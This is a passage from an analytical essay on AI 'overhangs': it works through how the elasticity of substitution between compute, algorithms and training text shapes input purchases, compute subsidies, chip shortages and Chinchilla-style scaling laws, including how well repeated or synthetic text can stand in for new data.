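The calculations in the last section assumed that developers already had a hundredfold stock of hardware. But developers have to buy their inputs, and few will spend much on chips that add half a percent to output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, therefore affects how large a stock becomes, as well as how much it adds to output once the scarce input becomes available.

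Suppose a developer wants a given output at the lowest cost, and a unit of input a costs pa and a unit of b costs pb. If a dollar spent on a adds more output than a dollar spent on b, the developer can save money by buying more a and less b. This stops paying when both dollars add the same amount, which means that MPa/MPb = pa/pb. In the CES function,

MPa/MPb = [θ/(1 − θ)] × (a/b)^(−1/σ).

Setting this equal to the price ratio and taking logarithms gives the proportion in which the developer buys the two inputs:

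ln(a/b) = constant + σ × ln(pb/pa).

The constant is σ × ln[θ/(1 − θ)], which is zero when the weights are equal. If a becomes 100 times cheaper and the price of b stays the same, a/b rises by a factor of 10 at σ = 1/2, 100 at σ = 1 and 10,000 at σ = 2, and doesn't change under fixed proportions. A cost-minimising buyer therefore buys less of a cheap input, relative to the other input, when the two are complements than when they are substitutes.

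The table follows a developer with a fixed budget of 2 and equal weights. Both inputs cost 1 at first, so the developer buys one unit of each and output is 1. Then the price of a falls to 0.01. The last column gives the factor by which output would rise if b later caught up with a.

| σ | Purchases of a | Purchases of b | Share of budget spent on a | Output | Jump if b catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
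| 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1% | 1.98 | none |
| 1/2 | 18.2 | 1.82 | 9% | 3.3 | 5.5 times |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 50% | 10 | 10 times |
| 2 | 198 | 0.02 | 99% | 50.5 | 3.9 times |

With a ready-made hundredfold stock, the jump at σ = 1/2 was fiftyfold. Here it is only 5.5-fold, because the developer had little reason to buy so much of *a*. The largest jump, about tenfold, now comes at a σ just below 1. Strong complements look the most dangerous when the stock already exists, but they produce hardly any jump when a developer has to buy it at market prices.

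If b later becomes 100 times cheaper too, the same budget buys 100 units of each input, and output reaches 100 whatever σ is. The developer then needs about 82 more units of a if σ = 1/2, and about 98 more under fixed proportions. How suddenly output rises depends on how fast sellers can deliver those extra units.

### How an idle stock can build up anyway

A stock of AI inputs can build up because other people produce them for their own purposes. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) describes what already existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and those chips could also train language models. Chip factories could switch quickly to new designs, and vast amounts of text were in digital form. Nobody had paid for any of this to build a chatbot,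 so the low marginal product of chips in AI had not kept the stock small.

The developer may also not need to hold a stock in advance if it can buy one quickly once the scarce input arrives. AI companies bought chips this way for several years by outbidding smartphone makers and other customers for time in existing factories, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Once there are no other customers left to outbid, getting more chips requires new factories, which take two to four years to build, sometimes longer.

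The demand formula also assumes that b has a price, but no sum of money reliably buys a particular insight by next month, a dataset that nobody has collected, or a government's permission to train a larger model. A developer who can't buy more b keeps buying a for as long as another unit is worth its price. Suppose b is stuck at 1, σ is 1/2 and the selling price of output stays the same. If the developer bought one unit of a at the old price, a hundredfold fall in that price raises the purchase to 19 units. If b later rose to 19 as well, output would increase tenfold. Under fixed proportions, the developer would still buy only one unit of a after the price fell.

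Finally, buyers can be wrong or unsure about what is scarce. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that some companies now hedge by contracting for more computing capacity than they need, and that some startups have had to resell capacity because the demand they predicted never came. Buyers can also mistakenly order too little. CNAS points out that a company that expects an electricity shortage orders fewer chips, which gives chip makers less reason to expand. Makers of advanced chips and memory invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they had recently overbuilt. Their customers had double-ordered to be safe during the post-pandemic shortage, so much of the apparent demand was not real.

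Albergotti (2026) reports in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that leading AI laboratories were worried they had bought too little computing power, only months after talk of a bubble.

### Subsidising compute to slow work on algorithms

Barnard wanted to steer AI progress towards compute, and the obvious way to do that is to make compute cheap. Barnard argued that this would work if compute and algorithms are substitutes, because developers would switch from algorithms to compute. If they are complements, cheaper compute makes developers want better algorithms too.

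The table supports this for a developer with a fixed budget. After the price of a falls, purchases of b drop from 1 to 0.02 at σ = 2, stay at 1 at σ = 1, and rise to 1.82 at σ = 1/2. If b is work on algorithms, the subsidy reduces that work only when σ is above 1. Under fixed proportions it could backfire, because algorithms, rather than compute, would then limit progress.

AI budgets are anything but fixed, though, and this moves the threshold. Let η be the percentage by which customers increase their purchases of AI output when its cost falls by one percent. Cheaper compute lets developers use less b for each unit of output, but it also leads them to produce more units. With c for the cost of one unit, total purchases of b are proportional to

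c^(σ − η).

When compute gets cheaper, developers do less algorithmic research only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and algorithms, is greater than η, the price elasticity of demand for AI capability. A fixed budget means η = 1. If σ = 2 and η = 3, compute and algorithms are good substitutes, but a compute subsidy would still increase algorithmic research. The subsidy would shift developers' mix towards compute without giving a government the reduction in total algorithmic research it wanted.

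A general compute subsidy also makes algorithms cheaper, because research on algorithms uses a great deal of compute. A subsidy for final training runs alone would avoid this, but laboratories can move chips between uses, so someone would have to check how they used them.

Barnard's example for complements also contains a mistake. Output starts as min(a, b), and Barnard writes that doubling the productivity of a changes it to min(a/2, b), so the firm will use twice as much b. The correct expression is min(2a, b), because each unit of a now does the work of two. A firm that wants the same output as before needs half as much a and no extra b. If it keeps spending the same amount, and both inputs cost 1, it will buy a third more b. It would use twice as much b only if it kept using the same amount of a and increased its total spending. Barnard was right that the use of b goes up, but overestimated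 the increase.

### DeepSeek and spending on compute

Better algorithms work like a cut in the price of compute, because developers need less of it for the same result. Early in 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek became widely known for R1, a model built on its earlier V3. V3 performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B, or better, with roughly a tenth of the training compute of comparable models. Many commentators concluded that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, disagreed and cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently.

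In an essay published at the time, the research organisation Epoch AI also expected spending on compute to rise, but it rejected the analogy because efficiency usually does reduce total use in today's energy markets. It argued that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy. If that elasticity is above 1, cheaper AI takes a larger share of all spending, and if it is below 1, a smaller share. This elasticity is different from the σ that determines overhangs. AI might replace office work very easily while compute remained a poor substitute for algorithms in AI labs.

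Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in the main stage of training had been falling by a factor of about three a year. Over the same years, spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. The essay gives two reasons for this growth in spending. A better algorithm makes very large training runs more attractive because developers can expect more from them. It also makes AI services cheaper, so customers buy more of them in place of other things, including human labour.

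This record shows that spending can rise as algorithms improve, but not that better algorithms caused the increase, because investors were also responding to the success of ChatGPT and to each other. The essay also notes that spending on computers grew to about 1 percent of GDP by 2000 while computing became vastly cheaper, but then the share fell, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. If AI reaches a similar point, a method that halves the compute for each task will mostly save money. If AI can replace workers across the economy, spending has far more room to grow, since wages make up about 60 percent of American GDP and computing hardware only about 0.6 percent.

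So far, spending has kept rising. The largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital expenditures in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that across the industry, the cost of compute is falling steeply but use is growing even faster. This suggests that η is currently above 1, which is unfavorable for the steering policy. The evidence is only suggestive, because AI systems also became much more useful over this period, and customers would have bought more of them even at the old prices.

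### What laboratories short of chips can tell us

Chinese developers have had trouble getting advanced chips since the United States began restricting exports of them in October 2022. If they build good models anyway, that would not necessarily mean that σ between algorithms and compute is high, so that better algorithms can easily replace compute.

The demand formula shows why this doesn't follow. When compute becomes more expensive, a cost-minimising laboratory uses less of it relative to research at every σ above zero. Measuring σ requires knowing how much both the ratio and the price changed. Suppose a laboratory uses a tenth as much compute per researcher as its competitors for the same results. Then σ is 1 if compute costs it ten times as much, but 1/2 if compute effectively costs it a hundred times as much. Nobody knows the right price for chips that a company cannot legally buy.

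It is also unclear how short of chips these laboratories are. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a middle estimate that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of the country's total.

The comparison also holds only if the results are equal, which Newman doubts. He estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by around eight months, and thinks that standard test scores understate the gap. Some Chinese developers also appear to train on text generated by American models. If so, some of the compute behind their results was used in American data centres and is missing from their own totals. He adds that American laboratories, with far more chips, have been working just as hard on efficiency. A chip shortage is evidently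 not necessary for progress on efficiency, though it may have encouraged some of it.

Epoch AI likewise saw V3 as fitting the usual rate of progress. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a tenfold saving takes about two years. V3 and Llama 3 405B both came out in 2024, so either DeepSeek was well ahead of the trend or Meta had used more compute than it needed.

DeepSeek's innovations are more informative than its shortage of chips. V3 stores what it has already read in a more compact form and spreads work better among its specialised parts. Epoch AI expects these methods to improve performance even in the largest training runs. If so, they would be worth most to developers with many chips, which would make them q-complements of compute but would not determine σ. Some other methods mainly help small developers catch up. Distillation, for example, trains a small model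 to imitate a larger one, and does much less to raise the value of additional chips.

### How much compute is unused now

Newman's essay argues that much of the overhang from before ChatGPT has now been used and that the rest may run out within a few years. He writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. But he also gives a doubling time of seven months, which implies only about 170-fold growth by May 2026, so either growth was faster at first or the thousandfold figure is too high. Under either figure, the release of the overhang was very fast by ordinary industrial standards but still took years.

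Some AI chips are idle because they have not been installed yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The remaining fifth to two fifths was a stock of unused compute, but most of it would probably be running within months.

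Much more compute was running, but for users other than the leading laboratories. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to other uses, such as selecting what people see on Instagram. If OpenAI had taken over every AI chip then running, its computing power would have grown about ninefold. That is a rough upper limit on how much it could have expanded at once, far below the hundredfold stock in the earlier examples. The room for such expansion is also shrinking. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with a 20 percent share and their compute grows a third faster than the total each year, they will use about 80 percent within five years.

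Companies quickly find uses for spare capacity. Elon Musk's company xAI had built a data centre called Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, but in Newman's judgement could not make good use of it. In May 2026 Anthropic, which had more customers than it could serve, agreed to rent the whole site. The price may be as high as $15 billion a year, including part of a second data centre. If a stock is idle because its owner lacks staff or customers, a competitor that has them will soon use it. The whole stock can stay idle only if every possible user lacks something needed to use it, such as an algorithm that nobody has found.

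There may still have been some spare capacity for running finished models at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that the newest Nvidia chips, running a large open model, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (pieces of text) a second. The low figure is for requests that include very long documents or programs. The world was processing about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both what users sent and what models wrote. These chips could have handled all of that if the requests were short or of medium length. But capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year and use about tenfold, so any spare capacity would soon disappear. The estimate is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are.

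By 2026 compute shortages were easy to find. OpenAI's finance chief said the company was not pursuing some projects for lack of compute, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. In October the one-year rental price of an H100 was 60 percent higher than a year earlier, according to one data firm, although such chips normally lose value as better ones appear. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites a venture capital firm's figures showing the H100 up 35 percent since January. A large stock of idle chips would be hard to reconcile with either increase.

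The scarce input has changed several times. An AI chip needs a processor, fast memory, a package that joins them, electricity and a building. These are needed in nearly fixed proportions, so total supply grows only as fast as the slowest part. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor production. That left a lot of processor capacity that AI companies could not use until packaging and memory caught up. According to CNAS, the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 was electricity for data centres. In 2026 it was chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was running some of its most advanced production lines above their planned capacity. The limit can differ between companies. Microsoft was still most concerned about energy in late 2025,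 while OpenAI reported early in 2026 that its limit had moved from power to chips.

CNAS expects the shortages to continue at least through the end of 2026. *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, in The New Indian Express, cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that memory will stay in short supply through 2027. More money will not help much in the short run, because some factory capacity is already under contract and unavailable at any price.

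However, a shortage of chips does not rule out an overhang in the running sense, because chips already in use can be reassigned. If a laboratory found an algorithm that made each chip far more valuable, it could stop serving some of its current customers and outbid other companies for rented machines, without waiting for a new factory. Contracts and competitors would slow it down, and it would have to pay for whatever it displaced. But it could eventually draw on all the hardware in use, which is growing every year.

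## Model size, training data and compute

A laboratory that put every chip it could rent into one training run would still need training data. How much the extra chips helped would depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between data and the run's other inputs. The evidence on this is unusually good because researchers have trained hundreds of language models, varying model size and the amount of text separately. Economists can rarely vary a factory's inputs in this way.

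### The Chinchilla law

DeepMind ran the best-known of these experiments. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, report on over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), which they trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They proposed this formula for the final loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

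N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text would still have. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. The formula is named after Chinchilla, a model the team built to test its findings. These studies measure loss with natural logarithms, so one unit of loss equals about 1.44 bits.

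Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training compute is C ≈ 6ND. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. The loss is lowest when one percent more parameters would reduce it as much as one percent more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that, because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of text to parameters stays almost constant as compute grows. That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

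### The elasticity between model size and text

The law determines σ at every combination of N and D, and the derivation takes only a few lines. The marginal product of an input is the fall in loss that one more unit brings:

MPN = αA/N^(α+1) and MPD = βB/D^(β+1).

Multiply each marginal product by the quantity of its input, and let s be the share of N in the sum of the two results. Along a curve of equal loss, any gain from a larger model must cancel the harm from less text. If the ratio N/D rises by one percent, N therefore rises by (1 − s) percent and D falls by s percent. The rise in N lowers MPN by (1 + α)(1 − s) percent, and the fall in D raises MPD by (1 + β)s percent. Together they raise the ratio MPD/MPN by 1 + α(1 − s) + βs percent, so

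σ = 1/(1 + α(1 − s) + βs).

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which puts σ between 0.75 and 0.78. When a developer splits its compute optimally, s is one half and σ is 0.76. Hao and Merrill (2026) arrive at the same figure in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*.

The original coefficients contain an error, but it has little effect on σ. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published graph, refitted the formula and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The original coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the new fit gives about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods and Chinchilla itself. The new exponents are 0.35 and 0.37, so σ is about 0.74, and their standard errors of 0.02 would shift it by only about 0.01. Hao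 and Merrill also list exponents between 0.18 and 0.25 for three newer families of models, which imply a σ of 0.81 to 0.83. All these values of σ are below 1, but not very far below.

Barnard's post used the same law as an example. Barnard started to calculate σ, gave up and judged from a graph that it was roughly constant and that size and text were closer to perfect complements than to perfect substitutes. Barnard was right that σ is roughly constant and that the inputs are complements, but each can replace the other much more easily than this description suggests. Barnard's reason was that the gains level off when only one input grows, but this happens at every σ below 1.

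If α and β are equal, the law is equivalent to a CES function. Suppose both are 0.36, close to the new estimates, and measure output by how much both inputs would have to grow together to reach the same loss. If a developer starts with size and text in balance and makes the model 100 times larger, output rises 4.2-fold. If the text then also grows 100-fold, output rises by a further factor of 24. About 69 percent of the doublings in output therefore come only when the text grows, compared with 50 percent at σ = 1 and 100 percent under fixed proportions. The gains from enlarging the model alone have a fairly high ceiling. An infinitely large model trained on the original text would match a sevenfold increase in both inputs, which would take nearly fifty times the compute.

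Chips are not the same thing as parameters, however, because putting more text through a model also takes compute. To find the σ between compute and text, we can replace N in the law with C/(6D) and repeat the derivation. For a developer with less text than its compute calls for, the result is

σ = 1/(1 + α + (α + β) × s/(1 − 2s)).

At the best split, s is one half and the σ between compute and text is zero. More text would not help there without more compute, because training on it with the same compute would require a smaller model. With the original exponents, σ is about 0.61 for a model 25 times larger than the best size for its text, and it approaches 0.75 as the model grows further. Compute and text are therefore stronger complements than model size and text.

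### Gopher and Chinchilla

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended a different balance. They advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. With a hundred times as much compute, developers following this advice would train a model 30 times larger on about three times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both tenfold. Most of the largest models of the next two years were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, including DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters.

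Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attributed the difference partly to how the earlier team set the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the parameters. The earlier team used one schedule for all its runs, which made short runs look less effective than they could have been. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this contributed to the advice to increase model size faster than text as compute grows. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the two teams also defined parameters and compute differently, and that DeepMind counted all the parameters.

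To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The table gives the losses the law predicts for both models, and for an infinitely large model trained on as much text as Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original coefficients | Loss, refitted coefficients |
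|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Infinitely large model | unlimited | 300 billion | 1.94 | 1.95 |

The original coefficients imply that no model trained on Gopher's text could have beaten Chinchilla, however large (the unrounded losses are 1.941 at best for such a model and 1.937 for Chinchilla). The refitted coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues imply instead that a model trained on Gopher's text could have matched Chinchilla if it had about 2.2 trillion parameters, eight times Gopher's size. More compute could therefore have made up for the shortage of text, but it would have taken about seven times as much as Chinchilla used.

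The plentiful input was text. Developers left much of it unused because they believed it would add little, and they needed only a new rule for dividing the same compute between model size and data to get the gain. The gain was modest, since the refitted law implies that a balanced run could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate that the change of rule was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase in compute at the scale of 2023. The factor grows with scale because the two rules diverge further as compute increases. Their calculation assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and they acknowledge that for many models, outsiders don't know which rule the developers used.

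We would expect a gain this modest if σ between model size and training text isn't far below 1. DeepMind made Gopher four times too large but wasted only about half its compute. Under fixed proportions, the same mistake would have wasted more.

The new rule also affected the overhang in the running sense. A model uses about two operations per parameter to write each token, so Chinchilla needs a quarter of Gopher's compute to run. The same hardware could therefore run four times as many copies of a slightly better model.

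### How long the text lasts

Text was plentiful in 2022, but compute has been growing much faster. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute spent on the main stage of training grows about fourfold. A developer with four times the compute needs twice the text to keep the best ratio of text to model size.

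The next table shows how a shortage would affect the excess loss, which is the part of the loss above E, as a percentage of its starting value. It assumes that model size and text start in balance, that both exponents are 0.36 and that compute grows fourfold every year.

| Years | Compute | Excess loss if text stays fixed | Excess loss if text doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 80% | 78% |
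| 3 | 64 times | 61% | 47% |
| 5 | 1,024 times | 54% | 29% |

After one year, the shortage would hardly affect the developer. After five years, most of the possible gain from further compute would require more text, because without it the excess loss cannot fall below 50 percent.

How soon developers reach this position depends on how much of the web is worth training on. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses text from DCLM-Pool, a public collection of 240 trillion tokens of web pages. At 20 tokens per parameter, the whole pool would be enough for a model with 12 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 30,000 times Chinchilla's compute. If compute grows fourfold a year from Chinchilla's level in 2022, reaching that limit would take a little over seven years, or about four if only a tenth of the pool is good enough. The largest runs would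 reach it sooner, since some models of 2022 had already used more compute than Chinchilla.

These dates are rough, and developers can move them earlier or later. The pool contains only public web pages, so a company with private text has more. But many developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues mention ratios of around 2,000, which require ten times as much text as a ratio of 20 does for the same compute.

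Spending on training is indirect evidence of whether developers are short of text. Hao and Merrill model a monopolist that chooses the size of its model and the amount of text to maximise profit. For simplicity they assume fixed proportions between the two, although they estimate σ at 0.76. If text is the limit, the firm has no use for a larger model, so its training takes a fixed number of operations. When chips become twice as efficient for their price, it spends half as much on training. Actual spending on training has kept growing, which does not fit a firm limited by text. Developers may not yet be short of text, or they may be buying compute because they believe they will find a way round the shortage. With σ at 0.76, the firm would put some of the cheaper compute into a larger model, so growing spending is weaker evidence against a text shortage than it would be under fixed proportions.

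### Training on a fixed amount of text

Developers who run short of text can train on the same text more than once. According to *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023 found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, and that the gains then faded quickly. Four passes would let a developer use sixteen times as much compute before text became the limit, which is two more years of compute growth at the current rate.

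A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is known as overfitting. Kim and colleagues studied this problem by training models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With the standard method, a model with 300 million parameters began to overfit after too many passes through the data. Larger models helped only up to a point, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss the standard method could reach was 3.75. More compute could not improve on that, because every way of using it within the standard method made the model worse.

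A change to one setting made them useful again. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training, which makes it harder for a model to memorise individual passages. Developers usually set it at 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed more than 30 times as much. With that change, and with the other settings adjusted to match, larger models were better at every size they tried, and the loss followed

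L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. The floor for an infinitely large model was therefore 3.43. They lowered it further with ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions they averaged.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best loss with unlimited compute | Text the standard method would need for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
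| Strong weight decay, ever larger model | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Ensemble of ever more models with 300 million parameters | 3.27 | not given |
| Ensemble of ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

All the losses below 3.75 in the table are extrapolations to infinite compute. Without extrapolating, Kim and colleagues combined five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times the text. They also used the approach to train a larger existing model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, scored an average of 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens.

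Running the model need not take much compute either. Kim and colleagues trained a single model with 300 million parameters on the original text and on text that an ensemble of eight models had generated. The single model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage. A laboratory could therefore use idle chips once for a large ensemble and afterwards run a model one eighth the size.

This is a small experimental example of an overhang. Before the change, a group with 200 million tokens and many chips had no good use for most of the chips. Once it knew about the better setting, it could use them immediately, and the gain was equivalent to having 2.3 times as much text, or about five times as much with ensembles. The web, growing 3 percent a year, would take more than fifty years to grow fivefold. But most of the benefit went to groups with many chips, because the combined method requires large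 models, many passes over the data and several training runs.

Only some improvements in algorithms would have had this effect. When text is scarce, a method that gets more out of each token works like an additional supply of text and so puts idle compute to use, whereas a method that makes each parameter more effective adds to what is already plentiful. In Hao and Merrill's model, when text is the limit, better use of text leads the firm to train a larger model and spend more on compute, while better use of parameters leads it to spend less. A forecaster who knows only that algorithms are improving therefore cannot tell whether spending on compute will rise or fall.

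The experiments also show how easily people can mistake a poor method for a limit of the data. Earlier researchers had found that a newer type of language model, which learns by filling in randomly hidden words, coped with repeated text much better than the usual type. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with 100 million tokens and models of 257 million parameters. The newer type reached a loss of 3.60 and the usual type 3.88. With strong weight decay the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage had come from poor settings in the older type. (The comparison is not exact, because the figure for the newer type is only an upper bound on its loss.)

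### A law for repeated text

The Chinchilla law comes from runs in which nearly every token was new, and it works less well when developers repeat their text. In its formula, the loss from too little text does not depend on model size, so doubling the text should help a small model as much as a large one. Xu and colleagues tested this with five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. They tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes over the text for each combination. Additional text helped large models more than small ones, presumably because small models lack the capacity to learn everything in it.

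They proposed a replacement called SoftQ. With U for the number of different tokens and k for a constant that sets how sharply one limit gives way to the other, it is

L = E + (A/N^k + B/U^(k/(1+α)))^(α/k).

SoftQ and the Chinchilla law each have five constants to fit. When Xu and colleagues fitted both to the runs with 100 to 300 million tokens and predicted the losses at 400 million, the typical error was 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.006 for SoftQ. SoftQ also did much better on the runs of Kim and colleagues.

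The outer exponent changes the loss on each curve but not the curve's shape, so σ depends only on the sum in brackets. That sum has the same form as in the Chinchilla law, with k in place of α and k/(1 + α) in place of β. The derivation above therefore gives

σ = 1/(1 + k(1 − s) + ks/(1 + α)).

σ is between 0.56 and 0.59 with the constants that Xu and colleagues fitted to their own runs, and between 0.41 and 0.52 with the constants for Kim and colleagues' runs. Model size and text thus look like stronger complements when text is limited and the training method is well tuned. At a constant σ of 0.57 and equal weights, making the model 100 times larger multiplies output by only 2.4, and then using 100 times more text multiplies it by another 41.

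The outer exponent does affect whether size and text are complements in the weaker sense (q-complements). Under the Chinchilla law, when output is measured as the fall in loss, more text leaves the marginal product of model size unchanged, so the two are not q-complements even though σ is below 1. They are q-complements under SoftQ. The widening gap between large and small models therefore does not by itself show that σ is lower than 0.76. The lower σ comes from the fitted value of k.

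That value is uncertain. It is 0.80 for one set of runs and 1.45 for the other, although both use text from the same collection. The estimates of E differ even more, at 0.31 and 2.44. Fitting five constants to about twenty runs can evidently give very different estimates for the same kind of training. The largest runs were also tiny by industrial standards. A σ of about one half is a reasonable guess for text-limited training at this scale, but extending it to trillions of tokens would be risky.

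Other work supports the idea that model size and the amount of text interact, but doesn't settle how strongly. *Skaling* (2026) compares another law of this kind with the Chinchilla law on Farseer, a large set of training runs. When both laws were fitted to the full set, the new law's error was about half the Chinchilla law's for combinations of size and text inside the tested range, and clearly lower for somewhat larger models or amounts of text. The new law was hardly better for combinations far outside the range, which matter most for an overhang, and a variant of the Chinchilla law did best there.

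### Turning compute into data

If developers could use chips to make good training examples, a shortage of human text would matter much less. Some methods do this on a small scale by using extra compute to get more out of existing text. Xu and colleagues had their models predict each passage twice, once normally and once with random words hidden. This takes more compute per step, but it was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text when the models had 200 to 400 million tokens, and only 1.06 times as much when they had 100 million.

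Kim and colleagues also trained a model with 300 million parameters, used it to generate new text, and then trained a fresh model of the same size on the original and generated text together. The second model was much better than the first and matched the floor of 3.43 for infinitely large single models. The generated text contained no facts from outside the original 200 million tokens, so the gain must have come from using those tokens better. One explanation is that the second model in effect combines what it learns from the text with what the first model learned. In a 2026 study summarised by Xu and colleagues, the same group used models to rephrase existing documents and found that the loss on ordinary web text fell as they generated more.

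Text without any human source has done less well. Stern and colleagues tested whether artificial patterns could prepare a model for language. The patterns included long strings of correctly nested brackets and the output of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. A computer can produce both in unlimited amounts. With only 100 million tokens of real text and a fixed amount of compute, repeating the real text gave a lower loss than using some of the compute to train on any of the artificial material. The same held for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens.

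For an overhang, the more relevant experiment adds the artificial material on top of the normal training instead of keeping the budget fixed, because the extra chips would otherwise sit idle. Stern and colleagues also ran this experiment and found that the material helped with 50 and 100 million tokens of real text, but the benefit had disappeared by one billion. The earlier successes were also fragile. Stern and colleagues reproduced a reported gain of about 5 percent from cellular automata, but when they changed the random numbers used to start training, the model without the artificial material caught up.

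The models forgot most of what they had learned from the artificial patterns once training on real text began. Mixing the patterns with real text throughout training prevented the forgetting, but did not significantly improve the loss on real text. The researchers do not conclude that synthetic data are useless, and another group, also in 2026, reported better test results from similar material at larger scales, though no lower loss. Together, these experiments suggest that compute can replace some text when a model reworks human writing, but very little when a simple program generates patterns.

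Reinforcement learning can add information that the original text did not contain. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. More compute allows more attempts, and the check adds new information about each one. This works most naturally for computer programs and mathematical proofs, which a machine can often verify. A reliable check is much harder to build for a business plan or a historical essay. The values of σ above do not apply to this kind of training, because they come from models that learned to predict text.

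Training still requires suitable tasks and reliable checks, and these may become scarce in place of text. If developers found a cheap way to produce both, chips that now add little for lack of text could become useful in the time it takes to run the training. The gains would probably be largest in subjects where answers are easy to check.

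## Algorithms and compute in training

When a laboratory has enough data, the value of its chips depends on its training methods. Researchers usually combine the two as effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an index A of algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the operations, A rises tenfold. The laboratory can then use a tenth of the compute for the same result, or use all of it for a result that would have taken ten times as much with the old method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* plots this as a line on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute. A better method shifts every point on the line left by the same distance.

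Effective compute, A × C, is a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 1 on each input, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 regardless of how effective compute translates into loss. On this view, the number of chips a laboratory has doesn't affect its proportional gain from a new algorithm. A tenfold better algorithm multiplies effective compute by ten whether the laboratory has 1,000 chips or 100,000.

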